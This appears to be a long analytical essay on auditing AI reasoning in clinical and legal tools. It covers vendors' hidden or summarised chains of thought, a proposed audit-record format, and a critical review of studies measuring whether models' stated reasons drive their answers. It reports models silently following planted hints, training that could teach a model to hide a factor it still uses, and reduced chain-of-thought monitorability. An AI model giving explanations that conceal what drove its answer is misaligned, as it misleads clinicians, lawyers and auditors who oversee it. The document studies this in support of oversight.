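AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all of its thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's current documentation states, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." A different model writes the summary. The newest models return no summary unless the customer requests it, so a vendor that keeps the default will have no readable reasoning to give an auditor.

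OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (June 2026 edition) describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning and customers get a summary only if they request one. This still seems to be the practice, since Vercel, whose software passes requests on to OpenAI, documents the summary option with an example that uses GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking* states that its API, the interface through which other software uses the model, returns only the summary. A newer edition in Japanese, Google's *Gemini の思考*, says that a block of thinking may arrive without a summary.

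Google also tells developers that the summaries show how the model reached its conclusion. The summaries may be good enough for fixing a prompt, but an auditor shouldn't rely on them, since even the full reasoning text may omit what influenced the answer.

Some Claude models write progress updates between tool calls. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching the system, not as reasoning. If the customer has turned on reasoning summaries, the updates arrive in the same format as the summaries, and the customer can't tell them apart. An auditor could easily mistake a note written for the user for a step in the reasoning.

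All three developers send the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the model can continue from it when the software sends the conversation back. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) points out that applications receive a copy of the raw text that they aren't meant to read. A hospital may therefore have the complete chain of thought on its own servers but be unable to read it. On several current Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, only the account that created the encrypted text, or an account linked to it, can use it, so an outside auditor working from an unlinked account couldn't even send it back to the model.

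The customer can see how long the reasoning was, because developers charge for it by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In one example in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens in a response were reasoning that the customer paid for but couldn't read.

Developers withhold their models' reasoning largely for commercial reasons. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it cited competitive advantage. Willison, who builds software on language models, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals training their models on its reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he called the policy a big step backwards for transparency. Anthropic says it encrypts Claude's thinking to prevent this kind of copying, known as distillation. It also argues that distillation is a safety risk, because the copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

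These interests are real, but they don't justify never showing a hospital's safety committee the reasoning behind one harmful recommendation. A developer could decrypt a single trace for an auditor who has promised confidentiality, much as the judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria requires companies to show disputed trade secrets to an authority or court.

A hospital can't test a current Claude model by altering its reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, because Anthropic requires customers to return the encrypted reasoning unedited and doesn't let them write the start of the model's response. The hospital can still test the model by altering the patient's chart, but it should then start a new query, because several of these models reject old reasoning when the conversation before it has changed.

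Hospitals and law firms can avoid most of these limits by running a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that anyone running the company's open-weight models can access the raw chain of thought, but advises against showing it to end users. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, most of the models available through its service return their reasoning, though OpenAI's o-series does not. A hospital that runs its own model can also keep the exact version for years. Whether running its own model is worthwhile depends on how well the model performs on the hospital's cases.

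### What developers say about it as evidence

The raw reasoning text isn't a dependable account either, as the companies that can read it have reported. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models often used hints planted in their prompts without mentioning them in their reasoning, though the models they tested are now old. An outsider who repeated the test on a current Claude model would see only summaries of its reasoning, and if a hint was missing, couldn't tell whether it was absent from the reasoning itself or had been lost in the summary.

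Many researchers still consider the chain of thought worth protecting. OpenAI staff co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reports that monitorability, or how well someone can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought, is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview adds that this decrease underlines the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

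Training can make the chain of thought less informative. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, the score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is a true account of how the model reached that answer. If the grader also scores the reasoning, it can judge only the text, so a plausible but unfaithful account scores as well as a faithful one.

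The model discussed earlier refused a man a clinic appointment because his notes mentioned missed appointments. Suppose its developer notices such remarks in its reasoning and gives them a low score during training. The model's score will rise just as much if it merely stops mentioning missed appointments as if it stops relying on them. The grader can't distinguish these outcomes, and if the model still relies on missed appointments, an auditor has lost the only visible sign of the problem.

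A grader that checks each step against the patient's chart and the scoring table is less vulnerable to this, because the model has to get the steps right to earn the reward. Such training may well make traces more valid, but it doesn't ensure that the answer depended on the steps. A hospital choosing between products could reasonably ask whether the developer rewarded the wording of the reasoning and, if so, what the grader checked.

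### A structured record: TRACE

Because the raw reasoning is unavailable and may be unreliable, some researchers want systems to produce a separate record for auditors. *TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence; Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard format for this record. The format labels each claim by type, such as causal, predictive or legal, because each type requires different support.

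Chang and Chang intend the format for agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Their main rule is that an agent may not make a lasting change, such as storing a fact in its memory or proceeding with a plan, until there is a record that includes a verdict. They compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate a crash but doesn't fly the plane.

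They also describe an eight-stage procedure for turning ordinary text into a record. The stages aren't mandatory, and a developer can replace any of them or use a single model call to write the whole record. The procedure builds on Chang's earlier method, CRIT, which identifies the claim and the reasons for it, checks the evidence and its sources, and looks for rival explanations. It then checks whether the support would hold in another context and decides whether to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim.

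The entries below are an invented example of what a record might contain for the lawyer's question about a precedent. They use only some of the fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The earlier decision supports the client's argument that an undated notice is invalid |
| Claim type | Legal |
| Reasoning family | Analogical |
| Argument scheme | Precedent |
| Premises | The court held an undated notice invalid, and the client received an undated notice |
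| Warrant (why the premises support the claim) | Courts treat similar notices alike |
| Evidence | The passage from the law report, with its database reference |
| Defeaters (what would undermine the claim) | A later decision in the same search results upheld an undated notice |
| Missing | Whether the later decision binds this court |
| Failed gates (required checks not passed) | Contrary authority unresolved |
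| Final status | Defer |
| Repair | Read the later decision and compare its facts |
| Policy version | Firm research policy, version 2 |
| Consumer actions | Hold: the software did not add the case to the draft brief |

In an ordinary answer, the system could have described the decision as supporting the lawyer's argument and left out the later decision. This format has a field for contrary authority, and leaving it empty would at least prompt a question.

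The last row reflects Chang and Chang's insistence on separating the verdict from the decision about how to use it. The verdict concerns how well the claim is supported, and the software that reads it, which they call a consumer, decides what to do under its own policy. One firm's policy might allow a deferred claim in an internal memo but not in a brief. The consumer must not treat an incomplete or unreadable record as an acceptance. It must also write its own decision back into the record.

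Records are permanent, so a correction appears as a new revision linked to the original. If an AI tool made a correction as misleading as the partner's in Leiske, an auditor could see both versions in order.

Chang and Chang state that the scores in a record measure compliance with a declared policy, and that "no objective scalar of reasoning quality exists." In the example, a high score would mean that the record met the firm's research policy. If the policy didn't require a search for contrary authority, a record without one could get full marks. An auditor should therefore read the policy before the scores, and compare scores only between records written under the same version of it.

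One objection is that a language model may be writing the record of its own answer, with the same weaknesses that made the record necessary. Chang and Chang reply that the format lets people check an unreliable model's work, because each statement goes into a labelled field that software or a person can test. This is true of what the record includes, but the storage service accepts any record that fits the format, so one that never mentions the later decision could pass. An auditor would have to compare the record with the log of search results to discover the omission.

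The record also doesn't have to come from the system that produced the answer. With a closed model, the writer of the record can't read the raw reasoning. A TRACE record sets out the case for an answer and what became of it, which is useful for checking validity and completeness but is not evidence of faithfulness. There is also no evidence yet that it improves decisions. Chang and Chang present their flood rescue example as an illustration and leave experiments for later work.

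### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is the smallest cost of keeping a record. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, or roughly 3.7 megabytes at four characters a token. A hospital that sent a thousand inputs of that size every day would accumulate about 1.3 terabytes of text in a year, which fits on one hard drive. Most queries are far smaller, and OpenAI says the reasoning itself takes between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens. Scans and other images would take up more space.

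Patient privacy is a more serious concern. If the hospital saves the full input for every query, it creates many partial copies of each patient's chart, and data could leak from any of them. If the chart system keeps old versions, the hospital could instead store a list of the entries it sent and when it sent them. An auditor could then rebuild the input from the chart.

Anthropic warns that encrypted reasoning can contain private information that nobody sees when inspecting a transcript. A hospital can't remove a patient's name from text it can't read. It would be sensible to delete the encrypted blocks before sharing a log with an outside evaluator, who couldn't read them anyway.

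Hospitals can also limit what the model developer keeps, but this leaves them more dependent on their own records. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention arrangement keeps eligible customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Without it, OpenAI may keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. That is well short of the AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers' logs. With or without this arrangement, a hospital can't count on OpenAI to have a copy if a patient is harmed a year later.

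For a law firm, the main danger is that an opponent obtains the record. Courts have not settled whether AI prompts are protected in discovery, and a complete log contains both the client's secrets and the lawyer's doubts. A structured record increases the risk, because its "defeaters" and "missing" fields are a labelled list of the weaknesses in the client's case. The firm can't avoid this risk by deleting records once a dispute begins, because a court may penalize it for the loss.

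A firm could reduce the exposure by storing each record with the client's file, under the same access rules and deletion schedule. It could also keep the search log for every query and write a full structured record only when the answer goes into advice or a court filing. An auditor could still use the search log to check for omitted decisions. The firm would have fewer written assessments of its clients' weaknesses to protect, but it would have no record of why the tool rejected an argument that the lawyer never used.

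## Testing whether stated clinical reasons drive the answer

A hospital that can't read a model's raw reasoning can still change the patient's details and ask the question again. Several research teams did this in 2026, mostly with medical exam questions. When they removed a reason the model had given, the answer usually stayed the same. This could mean that the stated reasons have little effect on the answer, as some of the teams concluded, but an answer supported by several good reasons should also survive the loss of one. The better evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from edits that changed the answer without being mentioned in the explanation.

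### Removing the concepts a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used 150 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five possible answers. The researchers asked six models for step-by-step reasoning, an answer, and a list of the key clinical concepts behind it. Then they removed each cited concept from the question in turn and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

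CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

C is the set of concepts the model cited, A(q) is its answer to the full question, and A(q without c) is its answer with concept c removed. If a model cites five concepts and its answer changes after two of the removals, the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3 percent of the time. Removing a symptom changed it least often, at 19.2 percent, and removing an anatomical finding most often, at 31.8 percent. The average score was 0.212 when the model's answer was correct and 0.398 when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this difference a correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then explain them in plausible clinical language.

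Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with one another. On average, two models gave the same answer 81 percent of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8 percent (the number of concepts on both lists, divided by the number on either). The researchers therefore warn that agreement between models is weak confirmation of an answer. The warning is sensible, but the overlap figure doesn't support it well. When a single model answered the same question ten times, its own lists overlapped by only 3 to 14 percent, so two models differ about as much as one model does between runs. Some of the difference may also be wording. For example, "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" can describe the same finding.

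### When several findings support the same answer

Suppose the anticoagulation assistant were perfectly faithful. It adds up the CHA2DS2-VASc score, recommends an anticoagulant for any man who scores 2 or more, and lists the conditions it counted. An evaluator tests it on two 58-year-old men.

| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions cited | Hypertension, diabetes | Hypertension, diabetes, heart failure, earlier stroke |
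| Stroke-risk score | 2 | 5 |
| Score after removing one condition | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Does the recommendation change? | Yes, whichever condition goes | No, whichever condition goes |
| CFS | 2/2 = 1 | 0/4 = 0 |

The assistant used the same rule and reported it honestly both times, but it gets the highest possible CFS for the borderline patient and the lowest for the patient who most clearly needs the drug. CFS depends heavily on how close a case is to the point where the answer changes. A model is also most likely to get clear cases right, so correct answers could score lower than wrong ones even if every explanation were faithful.

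Removing one thing at a time can miss causes. If two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing either one alone changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which is about tracing causes inside neural networks, calls this overdetermination. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) acknowledges that its tests, which inserted one word at a time, can't detect a second sufficient reason for the same answer. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the same objection to removing single reasoning steps, because the test can't tell an unnecessary step from a redundant one.

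Bolla and colleagues list redundant cues among their limitations and suggest removing several concepts at once in future work. But in their worked example, they still describe concepts that didn't change the answer as post-hoc rationalisations.

That example concerns a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. The mother had taken lithium early in pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question is which further finding is most likely. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all these defects. It cited five concepts.

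Bolla and colleagues classed the facial features as unused because removing them left the answer the same. But the heart defect, which points to the same syndrome, was still in the question. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, while removing the mother's substance use did not.

The other two concepts, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism," are the model's own conclusions. As the paper presents the case, the question states neither, so there was nothing to remove. Bolla and colleagues still count both as removed, and as causal because the answer changed, but they don't explain what they edited. They report a score of 3/5, which would have been 1/3 if they had counted only the concepts that the question states.

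### Answers that change anyway

If an answer changes when there was nothing to remove, the model may have just answered differently the second time. To allow for this, an evaluator has to ask the unedited question again and count how often the answer changes. Bolla and colleagues don't report such a control, or the temperature setting, for their removals. But two of their other measurements can serve as rough substitutes. They asked each question ten times, and they tested each model on three rewordings that were supposed to keep every clinical detail.

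| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording | Repeated runs that departed from the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited, so their CFS values may largely reflect unstable answers. For the other three models, removing a cited concept clearly had more effect than rewording, so at least some of the concepts they cited probably mattered. The comparison is rough because rewording alters the whole question, and GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the new versions, may have changed some details.

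Instability could also produce the paradox about correct answers. Models tend to get questions wrong when their confidence is low, and low-confidence answers change easily. Bolla and colleagues found that the less consistent a model's repeated answers were, the higher its CFS (a correlation of −0.47). MedGemma's average CFS was 0.90 on questions where fewer than 70 percent of its repeated answers agreed. One possible explanation is that its first answer to some of these questions was unusual, so it returned to its normal answer after any edit and every concept counted as causal.

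### Whether correct answers have less faithful reasons

Studies that measured faithfulness in other ways don't support the paradox. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed chains of thought that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69 percent of the unfaithful ones came with wrong answers. The chains that people judged faithful also tended to get lower scores on the usual step-removal test than those judged unfaithful.

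Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of chains, where the labels came from experiments with hints rather than readers' judgments. This second test matters because Jacovi and Goldberg would object that human labels measure only whether an explanation is plausible.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across its datasets and models. It does report that uncertainty in the final answer correlated with unfaithfulness to the reasoning (correlations between 0.33 and 0.80). Bolla and colleagues, however, found that less stable answers looked more faithful. The two measures probably cannot both be right about uncertain answers.

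In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham and Stringham (2024) examined a faithfulness measure from Lanham and colleagues that compares a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. After they corrected it for models' preference for certain answer letters, the measure followed accuracy so closely (R² = 0.74) that they doubted whether it measured faithfulness at all.

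A correct answer gives a hospital no good reason to distrust the explanation more, and it isn't a sign that the explanation is faithful either. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) sorted reasoning chains by whether the answer was correct and whether the chain was faithful. More accurate models still produced a substantial share of unfaithful chains.

### Editing the question and reading the new chain

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four collections of medical questions. Some edits altered the question, for example by changing the patient's age or sex, replacing "mild" with "severe," or negating a phrase such as "complains of." Others damaged the chain of thought. After each edit, they examined both the explanation and the answer.

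One question asks which drug doctors give to prevent acute mountain sickness, a short-term illness that climbers get. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic." Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease that affects people who live at high altitude. The model's new chain of thought described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness," explained the treatment for the acute illness, and gave the same answer.

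Acetazolamide may well still be the best of the four options. This was typical. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5 percent of them neither thought the edit clearly made a different answer correct. That figure includes questions the edit had made ambiguous. Keeping the original answer was therefore usually reasonable, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a model took in the edit.

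A measure that rewards changed answers would also reward mistakes. The two clinicians reviewed 75 cases in which a model had changed its answer. One judged 17 percent of the changes clinically harmful and the other 33 percent, and both judged the new answer harmful in 10 cases. In one of those 10, a model reclassified a patient with signs resembling sepsis as non-urgent after a change to the patient's age or sex.

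The removal test has the same weakness. Bolla and colleagues didn't ask clinicians which removals should change the answer, so a low score could mean either that the model didn't use the concept or that removing it shouldn't have changed the answer.

Xu and colleagues therefore recorded whether the new chain mentioned the change and whether the answer changed after each clinically meaningful edit. The table gives their results for 10,615 edits to age, sex, severity or negation, across the 11 models whose chains they could read.

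| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain doesn't mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

They use the 72.9 percent figure as their main measure of how often the reasoning is disconnected from the question. They detected mentions by searching each chain for the new word. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that this rule caught nearly every real mention but also counted many false ones. Using a language model to judge the chains instead gave 74.3 percent, so the result doesn't depend much on the method.

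The meaning of the 72.9 percent figure is less clear because it combines two kinds of case that an auditor would want to count separately. In the first, the chain omits a clinical change that didn't affect the answer. A faithful chain only has to state the reasons the answer depended on, though Xu and colleagues argue that it should mention the change even if the answer stays the same. If a question asks for the treatment of a simple fracture and the patient is now 75 instead of 45, a doctor might reasonably leave the age out. In the second, the chain states something that is no longer in the question, as the mountain sickness chain does, which is a worse failure.

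The right-hand column is more useful. The answer changed after 19.5 percent of the edits, and the chain of thought mentioned the new detail in only about 15 percent of those cases. The changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers ran these models so that the same input should produce the same output. One model, Meditron-7B, changed its answer more than half the time and was no more accurate than guessing, but the 15 percent figure is about the same without it. In most of these cases, a clinician reading the explanation would not have known that an edit to the patient's details had changed the answer.

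### Damaging the chain or leaving it out

Two further tests checked whether the models needed their written reasoning. In the first, Xu and colleagues cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, swapped two steps, changed a number or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then let the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of them. Seven models did slightly better with damaged reasoning, but the improvement was statistically reliable for only two.

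The damage was fairly mild, however. The altered number was chosen at random and may not have mattered clinically. One of the irrelevant sentences was a reminder about the order of operations in arithmetic. None of the edits made the chain state a false clinical finding, which would have been the equivalent of the percentage that Lanham and colleagues changed in a mathematics problem. The model could also still see the question, so it could have worked out the answer again without the damaged text, as a careful doctor would if she noticed a gap in her notes.

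In the second test, nine open models answered with no chain of thought. Answering directly improved accuracy by a median of 0.4 percentage points, and three models did more than 10 points worse when they had to write out their reasoning. So for most of these models, the chain wasn't necessary to answer exam questions. The test doesn't show whether a model used its chain when it did write one.

Xu and colleagues call a reasoning chain "decorative" when it doesn't drive the answer. They say this is a weaker claim than calling the chain unfaithful, which would mean that it also misdescribes whatever did drive the answer. A decorative chain can still help a reader check the answer if its steps are valid, which evaluators can test separately with clinical rubrics.

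### Removing evidence from commercial models' questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again. Only 10 to 12 percent of these removals changed the answer.

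Afolabi and colleagues removed text from the question and left the model to write new reasoning, although they describe this as removing reasoning steps. Their example shows why the answer might not change. A baby boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells with large pockets containing microbes. Together these suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections," but the next sentence still mentions his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the hair and blood cells would suggest the same diagnosis. Exam questions often contain several clues to one answer, so this kind of test will tend to show that no single clue was necessary.

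The researchers also found that removals corrected wrong answers more often (14 to 31 percent of the time) than they spoiled right ones (5 to 11 percent). They consider this likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers at first, and Afolabi and colleagues don't report asking the unedited questions again. A model that gets a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt, even if the evaluator removes nothing.

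Their experiment with hints provides stronger evidence because redundancy can't explain the result. They told the models, in a line added to the question, that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90 percent to between 13 and 26 percent.

GPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51 of the 100 cases with a wrong hint and in none with a correct one. Claude was just as likely to follow a wrong hint when it mentioned the hint as when it didn't. The explanations were limited to two to four sentences, and a search for set phrases may have missed a subtle acknowledgement. Even so, the hint often decided the answer, and a physician reading the explanation would usually have seen only medical reasons.

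Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. When the correct option was B in all three example questions, the models almost never wrongly chose B on the next question, and none of their explanations mentioned the position. Much older models did worse when Turpin and colleagues tested them.

### Deleting steps from the written reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing one sentence at a time from each model's written reasoning and checking whether its answer changed. On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6 less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48 percent for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. An open-weight OpenAI model answered 62 percent of the medical questions with a single letter, which left no reasoning to test.

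These medical figures need independent confirmation. Basu and Chakraborty report that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 42 percent of MedQA questions correctly, while Afolabi and colleagues measured 89 percent for the same model on the same benchmark. Sampling error on 100 questions can't explain a gap that large, so one of the teams probably had a problem with its prompts or scoring.

Basu and Chakraborty also try to answer the objection about redundancy. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient alone, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of the routes, so the answer should change at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, removing a step changed its answer 0.1 percent of the time. They conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 separate routes, which is absurd.

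The inequality sets an upper limit on k, not a lower one. If the answer changes at most 1/k of the time, and it changed 0.1 percent of the time, then k is at most 1,000 and could be 2. Two independent routes are enough for an answer to survive the loss of any single step, as happened with the second man in the anticoagulation example.

### How old the tested models are

None of the four main studies tested a model from the current frontier, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

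| Study | Models tested | How often the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bolla and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and five open models | 23% of removals |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | 19.5% of edits (open models only) |
| Afolabi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10–12% of removals |
| Basu and Chakraborty | 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini | Under 2% of removals for Claude Opus 4.6, 24% for o4-mini (medical questions) |

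GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, more than two years before GPT-6 Astra. Most of the open models in Xu and colleagues' study are small and about as old, and the most accurate of them got 68 percent of the questions right. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, so they are about a year behind the frontier. Only Basu and Chakraborty tested leading commercial models from 2026, and their results show the clearest sign of a problem among the medical studies.

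The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable, because the teams changed different things, and they can't be confidently extrapolated to newer models. If more capable models still tend to rely less on their written steps, as Lanham and colleagues found, the newest ones may rely on them even less when answering exam questions. A model may need its written reasoning for harder material, such as a long hospital chart with conflicting entries, but none of the four studies tested removals or edits on such charts.

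### Designing a better test

To test the anticoagulation assistant, an evaluator should start with patients for whom the answer ought to change when a condition is removed from the chart, such as the 58-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes. The evaluator could run his chart 20 times as it stands and 20 times without diabetes. If the assistant recommends the drug in 19 of the first set and 3 of the second, the recommendation depends on diabetes. If it recommends the drug 19 times in both sets, an explanation that cites his diabetes is not faithful. The first 20 runs also show how often the answer varies when the chart stays the same.

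It also helps to ask for the stroke-risk score along with the recommendation, because removing a condition from the man with four conditions should lower his score even though he still needs the drug. For questions that don't produce a number, the evaluator can record how often the model picks each option.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used the second approach on MedQA. One question gave a choice of psychiatric treatments. When the researchers removed the statement that the patient was alert and oriented, Claude's preferred answer switched from cognitive-behavioural therapy to inpatient treatment. When they removed the vital signs, Claude became somewhat more likely to choose its original answer, an effect that a test counting only changed answers would have missed.

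Matton and colleagues also tested details that the explanations hadn't cited. The patient's mental status was among the details that most affected GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations rarely mentioned it. CFS can't detect an influence like this because it only removes concepts that the model has cited. A model could therefore score a perfect 1 even if it turned patients away for missed appointments and never cited that reason.

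To tell a redundant reason from a decorative one, an evaluator can also keep the cited evidence and remove everything else. *CLIR-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about patients' measurements over time, includes both tests:

- Sufficiency is the model's accuracy with only the relevant evidence, minus its accuracy with the question alone.
- Necessity is its accuracy with the full record, minus its accuracy when the relevant evidence is missing.

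If a model uses a reason that is redundant with other information in the record, removing that reason changes nothing, but the model should still do well when given only that reason. If the model never uses the reason, neither removing it nor providing it alone should make a difference.

Another solution is to replace all the evidence at once, so that no second clue remains. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) applies this test to medical models that look up evidence before they answer, replacing everything they retrieved with irrelevant text. A model whose training had rewarded only correct answers lost 5.2 percentage points of accuracy, so its answers had mostly come from what it had learned in training. A version whose training had also rewarded faithful use of the evidence lost 16.6 points, from 75.1 to 58.5 percent. A hospital could run the same test on an assistant that retrieves guidelines, by giving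 it the wrong guideline and checking whether its advice changes. An evaluator of a legal tool can similarly swap the decision it cites.

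## Testing whether the cited legal authority drives the conclusion

Lawyers have to verify the authorities a tool cites, but a citation can pass every check even if the tool's conclusion never depended on it. An evaluator can test for dependence by changing the legal authority, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the verdicts. In the main study of this kind, models usually named the authority in the question but often gave the same verdict when the authority changed. This result is hard to interpret because the correct verdict also stayed the same in many of the cases.

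Some researchers instead use a logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. A solver can check whether a conclusion follows from a legal text once someone has translated the text into logic. This approach has worked well for tax forms but less well for contracts, where models have also generated solver results that the solver doesn't produce.

### Swapping the authority

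Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For most of their comparisons, the test has three steps:

1. Give the model the facts of a case and ask whether they violate a particular legal provision. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step, name the authority it relies on and finish with a verdict.
2. Give it the same facts again, but ask about an unrelated provision.
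3. Record whether the reasoning names the provision in the question, and whether the verdict changes.

Their example is a prisoner whose private medical correspondence was read by prison staff without his consent. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, while Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The model restates whichever article it is asked about, and finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. This difference is reasonable, since reading a prisoner's letters is an intrusion but not obviously inhuman treatment. If the model had found a violation of both, it might have been responding to the staff's bad behaviour without applying either article.

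The researchers used four datasets, with about 30 cases per comparison:

- ECHR contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention.
- SCOTUS contains opinions of the United States Supreme Court. The model has to say whether an opinion is mainly about a given subject, such as criminal procedure.
- ContractNLI contains non-disclosure agreements. The model has to say whether the agreement imposes a given obligation.
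- CaseHOLD contains excerpts from American decisions that cite a precedent. The model has to choose the precedent's holding from five options.

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their outputs, but the authority was already in the prompt and the instructions required them to name one. The verdict changed much less consistently, in 30 to 76.7 percent of cases on ECHR and SCOTUS, 43.3 to 50 percent on ContractNLI, and 0 to 21.7 percent on CaseHOLD. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor proxy for depending on it.

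### How often the verdict should change

To interpret these figures, readers need to know how often a perfect model's verdict would change. They can at least partly infer this from the study's design for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | What changed | How often the models' verdicts changed | How often a perfect model's would |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | The Convention article | 31.0–65.5% | Not reported |
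| SCOTUS | The subject area | 30.0–76.7% | At least 50% |
| ContractNLI | The contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 40% |
| CaseHOLD | The name of the precedent | 0–21.7% | 0% |

In CaseHOLD, Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of the cited case, with "Doe v. Roe." The rest of the excerpt and the five possible holdings stayed the same, so the right holding did too. Qwen3-8B never changed its answer, which is the best possible result. A lawyer who covered up the case name would also expect to reach the same conclusion from the surrounding text. They accept that the name may have been redundant, as single clinical findings often are in exam questions.

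The SCOTUS comparison also differs from legal practice, because a subject area isn't a legal authority. Half of the main sample consisted of opinions about criminal procedure, and each opinion has only one main subject. For that half, a perfect model would answer yes to criminal procedure and no to economic activity, so its verdict would change on at least 50 percent of the whole sample. Several models changed their verdicts less often than that.

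For ContractNLI, the correct verdicts differed in 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40 percent of the time. The real models changed theirs slightly more often, so the headline figure for this dataset isn't evidence that they ignored the obligation in the question.

### Cases where the correct verdicts differ

A fairer test uses only cases where the facts violate one article and not the other. A model that applies both articles correctly must then change its verdict, so an evaluator no longer has to guess whether an unchanged verdict was reasonable. Sadhu and colleagues drew new samples of such cases for ECHR and SCOTUS and tested five of the models on them.

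| Model | ECHR, correct verdicts differ | ECHR, main sample | SCOTUS, correct verdicts differ | SCOTUS, main sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 40.7% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
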